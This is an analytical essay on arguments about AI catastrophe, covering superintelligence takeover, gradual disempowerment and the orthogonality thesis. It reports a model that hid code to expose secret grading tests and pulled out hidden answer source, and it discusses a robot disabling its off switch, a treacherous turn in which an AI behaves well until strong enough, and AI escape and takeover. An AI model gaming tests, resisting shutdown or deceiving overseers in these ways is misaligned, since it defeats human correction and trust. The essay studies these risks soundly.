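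He is right that nobody has seen a failure of goals near the scale the argument needs. But GPT-4o's answer shows only that a model can describe good conduct, not that it will behave well when something is at stake. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tried with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to expose the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, this model was much more sophisticated than the agent with the bucket, and it still tried to raise its score instead of doing the task as intended.

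Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's feedback, fears the same pattern on a larger scale. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

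Christiano knows this kind of training as well as anyone, and he gave a testable mechanism for why a model might pursue the wrong thing. A takeover would also require the model to have a reason to seek power.

### The coffee robot and its off switch

Bostrom's reason for worrying about superintelligence is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

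Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee succeeds 99% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. If it first disables its off switch, the chance returns to 99%. Disabling the switch helps even though nobody has programmed the robot to value its own survival, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The calculation is the same if the robot's job is to deliver mail or cure cancer, and money and computing power would raise its chances in a similar way.

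In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this idea. They showed that, for a large class of decision problems, most ways of assigning value favor the choice that keeps more options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall from which it can settle in any of three rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of these four endings. With 99 rooms, it would come first in one ranking out of a hundred. Turner's team suggested that very capable agents would therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources at other agents' expense.

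Thorstad mainly attacks this step of the argument. He argues that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. A coffee robot that cared enough about obeying its owner would leave the switch alone and accept the 94%. Even an agent that does pursue power may not want much of it. The superintelligence view depends on machines pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that a wide range of intelligent agents would do so.

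He also has two good objections to the theorem. The first is that counting the possible sets of values doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to be a criminal. Yet nobody would conclude that he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training might do the same for a machine.

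His other objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the fork above offered 300 of these states against three rooms, a sheep-counting state would come first in about 99% of rankings. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to count sheep, and the problem of control would be solved. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep amounts to being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

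These objections show that the theorem can't be used to predict what trained machines will do, and Turner himself has warned against using it that way. They don't affect the calculation about the coffee robot, which involves no counting and assumes only a machine that cares a lot about its task and too little about everything else. Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's version requires. He wants proof about "a wide range" of agents, whereas Carlsmith says that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, and a single one might be enough if it were sufficiently powerful.

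But Thorstad has shown that instrumental convergence is not enough to support the argument. How dangerous a machine would be depends on how strong its scruples are, which depends on what its training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people get their scruples from a particular evolution and upbringing, which no developer knows how to reproduce. That may be true, but it is a claim about training, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

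### Whether people could take back control

Bostrom argued against relying too much on experiments. A misaligned machine that was still weak would do best to behave well, since bad behavior would get it corrected or switched off. It might wait until it was strong enough to win before turning on people, which he called the *treacherous turn*. One would therefore expect a weak misaligned machine to behave well in tests, just as a safe one would.

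Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. Engineers learned to build safer suspension bridges after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but a failure to control superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it.

Many critics reply that people would have plenty of chances to stop such a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. They said it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take so long to build that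 society could change course at many points.

Swoboda and colleagues think these replies underestimate a superintelligence, which could earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into computer networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. But most of these powers follow from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at skills such as persuasion and hacking. We can't learn from that definition how much persuasion can achieve against people who are on their guard, or how quickly a program can build a chip factory.

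They are more convincing on whether developers would stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. Developers would all have to recognize the danger in time and hold back. No leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the institute.) In September 2026 the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, but METR staff working inside Anthropic at the time were measuring progress at twice the earlier speed.

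Swoboda and colleagues also answer critics who locate the danger in human failings such as greed and carelessness, and who see no need to study superintelligence separately. These critics don't dispute any of the five steps, but they propose a simpler remedy, which is to reduce human failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this advice is empty if every conceivable mistake counts as a human failing, and that anyone who asks which failings would let a superintelligence escape is already studying superintelligence.

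On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

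This report matters more than September's warnings because the employees were describing tests of models that already exist. But the public can't see those tests, and "hard to contain" could mean anything from a clumsy sandbox escape to something much worse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* quotes one OpenAI employee who would "likely press that magic button" if it could slow AI development worldwide. There is no way to do that at the press of a button, and a company that stopped alone would give up its lead.

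### From losing control to extinction

Marcus could accept much of this and still complain, as he did in September, that nobody has explained how everybody dies. His complaint is about the last step of the argument, from a machine beyond human control to a catastrophe people can't recover from.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves, but can safely predict that it will win. They argue that asking for the exact moves misses the point, because anyone who could supply them would be as good as the program. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in chess both sides start with equal forces and neither can switch the other off. Even a superb program can lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen, and Marcus is asking what resources a superintelligence would start with. Yudkowsky and Soares also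 tell a story in which an escaped AI releases an engineered disease, but they offer it as an illustration rather than a forecast.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, came closer to what Marcus asked for. They examined whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each method would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread all over the planet, but they could not rule extinction out. They thought an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep itself running after nobody was left to maintain it.

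This helps Marcus more than it helps Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of the outcome. But superintelligence could be the larger danger even without causing extinction. If machines took permanent control, people might survive but never again decide their own future, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. It would require fewer of the steps that RAND found so difficult.

### AI as a normal technology

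The best-developed rival forecast comes from the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument is that AI is likely to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching. A new method has little effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organizations rearrange their work around it. American factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and fix them,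 contrary to the second step of the superintelligence argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that a superior intelligence would win control. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but their tools, knowledge and institutions make them vastly more powerful, and AI will be among those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think that an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

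That last point holds for a clumsy machine but not for the treacherous one Bostrom describes, which would do the small jobs perfectly. It also depends on organizations handing over power carefully, and the false report about the Chinese ship gives reason to doubt that they will.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the pace of change. Hong and colleagues gave leading models the ordinary work of Epoch's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they expect of people. The two best models scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues note that AI's effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. METR's finding of a doubled pace rests on such easily graded tasks.

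The main opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In it, an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz takes METR's assessment to mean that actual AI progress is several months ahead of that timetable.

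In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, and that many doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for approval. ChatGPT did reach 800 million weekly users within three years, but people can use a chatbot every week without changing how a hospital works.

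Their better reply is that an intelligence explosion would happen inside an AI company, which doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganize. The company writes its own software, runs its own experiments and has every reason to use its newest model as soon as it is ready. METR's assessment supports this, since it found the speed-up in the industry where slow adoption matters least. But an AI company still depends on others for chips and electricity, so the reply is stronger on how fast a superintelligence might appear than on what it could do next.

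The two sides have since found that they agree on more than their titles suggest. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that they were not predicting that AI's abilities would stop improving. That November, they and members of the *AI 2027* team wrote a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people very broadly, and that a system able to do so would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems.

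Their main remaining disagreement is whether such a system is close. Both teams said a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and favored making companies report what their models can do. A year later, the public evidence on whether an intelligence explosion has begun at Anthropic is a report from which the company removed most of the important parts.

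## The case that present harms could add up to catastrophe

AI might do permanent damage without an intelligence explosion or a machine seizing power. According to the gradual-harm view, the failures of deployed systems could accumulate until a society breaks down for good, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose any real say in their future. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the danger lies in today's systems or in future ones, because today's systems could be causing harms that are the start of the catastrophe.

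The idea has reached a wide audience only recently. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* cited a researcher who called the slow loss of human influence "a civilization-scale problem". People have complained for much longer about having to choose between present and future dangers.

### Replacing "near-term" and "long-term"

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) thought the quarrel between "presentists" and "futurists" was the wrong thing to focus on. He proposed dividing people instead by whether they developed AI for its intellectual interest or for the good of society.

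Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies, because the rules and research habits that people adopt now could shape what happens later. People who work on privacy or bias could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it still treats near-term and long-term concerns as separate categories.

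In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things, each a matter of degree. The table applies these four dimensions to two examples. The first comes from their paper, where they ask whether injustices from current systems could have irreversible effects on inequality.

| Dimension | Today's scoring systems make inequality permanent | A superintelligence escapes control |
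|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Far beyond today's |
| Impacts: how far off are the effects? | Decades | Perhaps three years, if Christiano is right |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Well for individual cases, poorly for lasting effects | Poorly |
| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Large | Possibly everyone |

Most people would call the inequality example "near-term" because the software already exists, but its worst effects might come decades after a takeover. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-run effects of current AI partly because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" covers them.

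The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat because a survey showed that few experts expected it soon. Two defenders of Bostrom replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

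Their dimensions help people state what they disagree about. But a harm's place in the table doesn't show whether it could grow into something worse, as proponents of the gradual-harm view claim it could.

### How small failures could end in collapse

The best-known version of this claim is in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024). She distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, which comes from a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from *accumulative* existential risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

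Electricity grids show how this could work. Suppose ten power stations can each supply 100 units and each is supplying 80. If one fails, the other nine have to supply about 89 each, which they can do. Now suppose demand gradually rises until each station is supplying 95. Nobody notices anything wrong, but the same failure would now require the other nine to supply almost 106 each, so they would overload and the whole grid would go down.

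Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to a whole society in a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". Several problems have been growing for years:

- Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts.
- Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs.
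- Governments watch their citizens closely, and the citizens trust them less and censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Automated trading has made markets unstable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who distrust the news and their governments can't agree on how to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

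Milder versions of several of these problems already exist, and they would plausibly make a crisis harder to manage. However, the scenario doesn't establish how likely any of this is. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, would also be a calamity even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't illustrate well how a modest shock could bring down a weakened one.

The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part to defend. Many civilizations have fallen, and the survivors or their neighbors built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. Her argument gives much stronger support to a weaker claim she also mentions, that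 accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how permanent loss could occur without any collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they have depended on people to function. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create songs and ideas and pass them on. If machines do all of this better and more cheaply, these institutions can keep growing whether or not people flourish.

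Competition would drive the change, because a firm that kept its human managers out of principle would lose business to one that didn't. People might try to use the law to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more money to do it again. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that people who lose influence in one part of society will find it harder to keep it in others.

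A national government shows how this might happen step by step. In 2024 the United States government got more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, most of it from people's wages. It therefore has a financial reason to want a healthy, educated workforce, apart from what voters want. It also needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. The hard-liners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

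Suppose companies in a democracy gradually replace most of their workers with AI. Taxes on wages fall from 80% of the government's revenue to 15%, and taxes on AI companies supply most of the rest. A new school used to pay for itself over time because educated workers paid more tax. Now it is only an expense, while a new data center brings in money, so ministers who want to balance the budget have a reason to favor the data center.

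The government then automates its own work. Software already assesses benefit claims, and AI starts to draft laws, run tax investigations and command drones. Each change saves money and may reduce errors, but it also removes someone who might have objected to an unlawful order or told a journalist about it. Robodebt's managers ignored Colleen Taylor's warnings, but she could later testify to the Royal Commission. An AI system that carried out the same policy might never have warned anyone.

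Eventually some voters want to undo all this. They can't threaten to strike, because the economy doesn't need their work. The AI companies warn that they will move abroad, and the ministry's AI advisers calculate, perhaps correctly, that bringing back human officials would leave the country poorer and militarily weaker than its rivals. The winning party drops its plan to reverse the changes. The country still holds elections, but they no longer change much, even though nobody has broken the law and no AI has plotted against anyone.

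Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough test of the first step, since their governments also depend less on taxing people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

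Another reason for doubt is that many governments treat retired people generously because they vote, even though they pay little tax on wages. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still serve them if it has to obey election results. Soldiers and officials help enforce those results, so replacing them with AI may be more dangerous than replacing taxpayers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for when such a change becomes an existential catastrophe. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. A government that lets AI make most of its decisions has not reached that point if the next government can take them back.

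### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who worries more about AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, gave the most detailed reply in 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will still own the AI companies. If AI systems can't own property, all the income will go to human owners, and governments could tax it and share it out. Most people might lose their influence, but Davidson sees no reason why presidents and heads of AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. He guesses that a world in which *everyone* loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

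Jan Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that owning something in name can mean very little. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king, unlike medieval kings, doesn't decide on customs duties or spend the proceeds. Kulveit expects AI systems in a ministry to serve the ministry rather than the people officially in charge of it.

Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, his son James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. This history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift. Still, it supports Kulveit's narrower claim that people can keep an office long after they have lost its power.

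Some people, including Richards and colleagues, hope that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would still need people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model of bargaining. In the model, the gains from trading with people shrink to zero as AI stops depending on them. Bargaining power protects people only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what the AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources people need.

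Suppose people need 8% of total output. If AI would lose 10% of output without people and another 5% in a conflict with them, it is better off giving them the 8%. If its dependence on them falls to 1%, it would lose only 6% in total, which is less than the 8% they need, so bargaining no longer protects them. A much richer economy could easily afford to support people, but AI could also outbid them for land and energy. Laws could still protect people if they stayed in force after people had lost their bargaining power, but it is again unclear who would enforce them.

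Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power. But it is less reassuring for most people, because permanent rule by a few dozen owners of AI would also be terrible.

### Would there be time to correct the course?

People who hold the superintelligence view also object on more practical grounds that a takeover might leave no chance to recover, whereas a gradual decline would give people years to understand what was going wrong. Davidson argues for this reason that most of the work should wait until the problem is clearer and AI can help solve it. Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* criticizes this response, listing delegation of the problem to future AI among the ways people avoid thinking about it.

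Having time doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and affordable substitutes were available. Governments have known about climate change for decades but have done far less about it, because nearly everyone uses fossil fuels and giving them up is expensive. If whole economies came to depend on AI, taking decisions back from it would be more like giving up fossil fuels.

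The decline might also be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) says that harms from repeated daily use attract less attention than a single catastrophe because they are harder to picture.

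The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would notice society sliding toward disaster and resist. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes things worse, and that their scenarios contain almost no strikes, protests or political movements against the slide. He expects the anticipation of superintelligence to cause major social conflict, perhaps before any such machine exists.

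This criticism of both scenarios' emphasis is fair but goes too far. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why they think resistance would fail. Still, the record so far partly supports Jedlička. A Dutch cabinet resigned, Robodebt ended when the government expected to lose in court, and nine American states have sued OpenAI. But the Dutch and Australian corrections came only after years of harm and relied on judges, journalists and officials whose work AI might later take over. Jedlička also doesn't promise that conflict would make people safer, and it could produce abrupt changes for the worse.

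*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions whether institutions now serve people well enough for protests and elections to correct them, as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they do not, the decline began earlier than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and remedies that rely on those institutions may fail. Robodebt offers some support for this doubt, since the government kept demanding unlawful debts for years even though it needed its citizens' taxes and votes.

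Davidson is right that a danger with no second chance deserves priority if it is near and about as likely as other dangers. But gradual disempowerment could make a takeover easier, because a misaligned AI would have much less to overcome in a country that had already automated its army and power stations.

### Does injustice have to threaten civilization?

The present-harm view leads to a different objection. A person jailed because of a false match has suffered an injustice, whether or not it brings civilization closer to collapse. If people justify preventing such harms by calling them existential risks, they treat the victim's suffering as important only because it might contribute to a catastrophe. Richards and colleagues come close to this objection when they write that "we don't need to invoke the specter of human extinction" to justify work on manipulation and other threats to democracy.

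In practice, the two ways of thinking can rank harms differently. Tens of thousands of families suffered in the Dutch benefits scandal, but in a country of more than 17 million people, their suffering was never likely to bring down the economy. An official who cared only about systemic collapse might reasonably have ignored them and worked on the security of the electricity grid. Kasirzadeh notes that not all of AI's social risks have existential implications, and she built her scenario from those that could affect whole systems.

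*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that declining shared prosperity may look like a short-term problem but could cascade into a catastrophe. But declining prosperity would be a good reason to act even if it never led to one.

The gradual-harm view doesn't have to make this mistake. A doctor can treat an infection both because it hurts the patient and because it might spread. But a hospital funded only to prevent epidemics might stop treating broken legs. People who use the accumulative argument to win funding or laws should therefore also give the ordinary reasons for preventing injustice.

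They could also support the same policies for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* recommends this approach for AI policy, borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". Independent audits of government software, for example, would help people the software treats unfairly and preserve officials' ability to correct it.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The most direct test so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), studied individuals rather than governments. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that kept users' identities private. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

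They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. The chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might press her to put economic growth above nature, although she doesn't really hold that value. Or it might draft a letter to the council for her that misstates her view, and she might send it anyway.

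The researchers found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and every other severe problem was rarer. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner dozens of times and apparently sent its words unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". But even a low rate can add up. If the rate of severe cases were one in two thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 of them daily.

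In a separate set of conversations rated by users, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a warning for companies that train chatbots on users' approval, and it fits the claim that people may willingly give up influence.

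The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. It also doesn't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people. To find out, researchers would have to track things like how much government revenue comes from wages and how often officials overrule AI recommendations. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of monitoring bodies for different sectors that would share data to detect risks building up across them, much as financial regulators do across banks.

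## Would a more intelligent machine be kinder?

People who fear a sudden takeover and people who fear a slow loss of influence both assume that very capable machines might not look after human interests. If enough intelligence made a machine good, both fears would be mostly misplaced. Many people find this idea natural because cruelty often looks like a failure to understand something, so it seems odd that a machine could outthink every scientist alive and still not see what is wrong with killing them.

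### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument for benevolence looks like this:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would find them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. What the moral truths require is good for humans.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 24% chance.

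*Moral realism* is the claim that there are moral truths. On this view, torturing people for fun is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. If realism is false, a machine that preferred paperclips to people would not be making a mistake, so there would be no error to correct by making it more intelligent.

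Even if moral truths exist, intelligence may not be enough to find them. A machine can check a proof or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, but it can't run an experiment to show that people ought to keep their promises. Perhaps nobody can fully understand why pain is bad without having felt pain, either.

The premise about being moved to act relies on *motivational internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be wrong involves some motive not to do it. A swindler who knows that fraud is wrong but doesn't care looks like a counterexample. Internalists can reply that he doesn't really believe it's wrong, or that he has a motive to stop but his greed outweighs it. But if greed can outweigh a person's moral motives, a machine's desire to make paperclips might outweigh its moral motives too. The argument for benevolence therefore works only if moral motives always outweigh other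 motives, which is more than many internalists claim.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and found that 56% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only 35% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

People often overlook the last premise because they assume true morality would favor them. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) warns that machines designed to be friendly might realize that humans do not matter and set us aside for some higher purpose. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described an extreme case in which morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would have a strong reason to take us apart and use the material for "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine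 converts almost the whole accessible universe but leaves the Milky Way to us.

Rejecting the premise that intelligence brings kindness doesn't show that an intelligent machine would be cruel or indifferent, since its makers might succeed in training it to be kind. But they couldn't rely on its intelligence to make it so.

### Hume and Kant on reason and desire

The dispute about whether moral knowledge moves people to act is much older than computers. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He thought people could use reason to work out how to get what they wanted, but not to decide what to want.

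Learning facts can still change some desires. A reader's comment under the Oxford University Press essay describes someone who wants a glass of gin, learns that the glass contains gasoline and no longer wants it. But he presumably still wants gin. In the same way, a machine that learned its factory was poisoning a river would change its methods only if the pollution conflicted with something it already wanted.

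Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself requires people to act morally. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working, so he has to make an exception for himself. Kant considered this irrational as well as wrong.

In 2010 Chalmers applied Kant's view to AI. If intelligence brings rationality and rationality brings morality, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers pointed out that a machine might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, and said his own sympathies were closer to Hume's. He also noted that a machine might discard its makers' values if it judged them irrational, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to control it.

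Kant's argument works only on someone who minds making an exception for himself. The dishonest borrower can keep the money while admitting that not everyone could do what he did. Kant would call him irrational, but he might still be very good at getting what he wants, and people worry about superintelligence because of that kind of ability.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) avoided the dispute about rationality by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence in this sense could serve nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. (On a graph with orthogonal axes, a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other.) He imagined machines that cared only about counting the grains of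 sand on the island of Boracay or maximizing the number of paperclips.

Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If anyone who fully understands a moral truth feels moved to act on it, a machine might still have stronger desires that override that motive. It might also lack whatever faculty people use to understand morality, yet be superb at planning. A critic could insist that such a machine wasn't fully rational, but that wouldn't make it less dangerous.

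A year later, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argued that anyone who denies this has to believe, for example, that a whole society that badly wanted to build an efficient paperclip maximizer, and had a million years and enormous resources, would be bound to fail. Armstrong also pointed out how varied human desires already are. If even one person has had some bizarre goal, a machine could presumably have it too.

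A navigation app works the same way on a small scale. It will guide an ambulance driver to a patient or a burglar to an empty house, and a better app would help both.

These arguments make it very hard to believe that intelligence guarantees good goals. But Armstrong acknowledged that they do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build. He thought the thesis mattered in practice mainly as a warning to designers that they would have to work carefully on a machine's goals.

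### Possible, likely, or what training would produce

When people say that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, they may mean any of three things:

- A superintelligence with terrible goals is *possible*.
- Such goals are *likely*, because many of the superintelligences that people might realistically build would have them.
- Such goals are *what training would produce* if companies reached superintelligence with methods like today's.

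The possibility of a superintelligent machine that would kill people to make paperclips refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but it doesn't show how worried people should be. A well-shuffled deck of cards could come out in perfect order, but this is too unlikely to worry about. Bostrom noted that his orthogonality thesis concerned what is logically possible. Estimating the risk requires evidence about which goals are likely or what training would produce.

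An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then write as though they had shown much more. In a poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and a comment may have influenced the answers to one poll, but even people who know the thesis evidently disagree about what it means.

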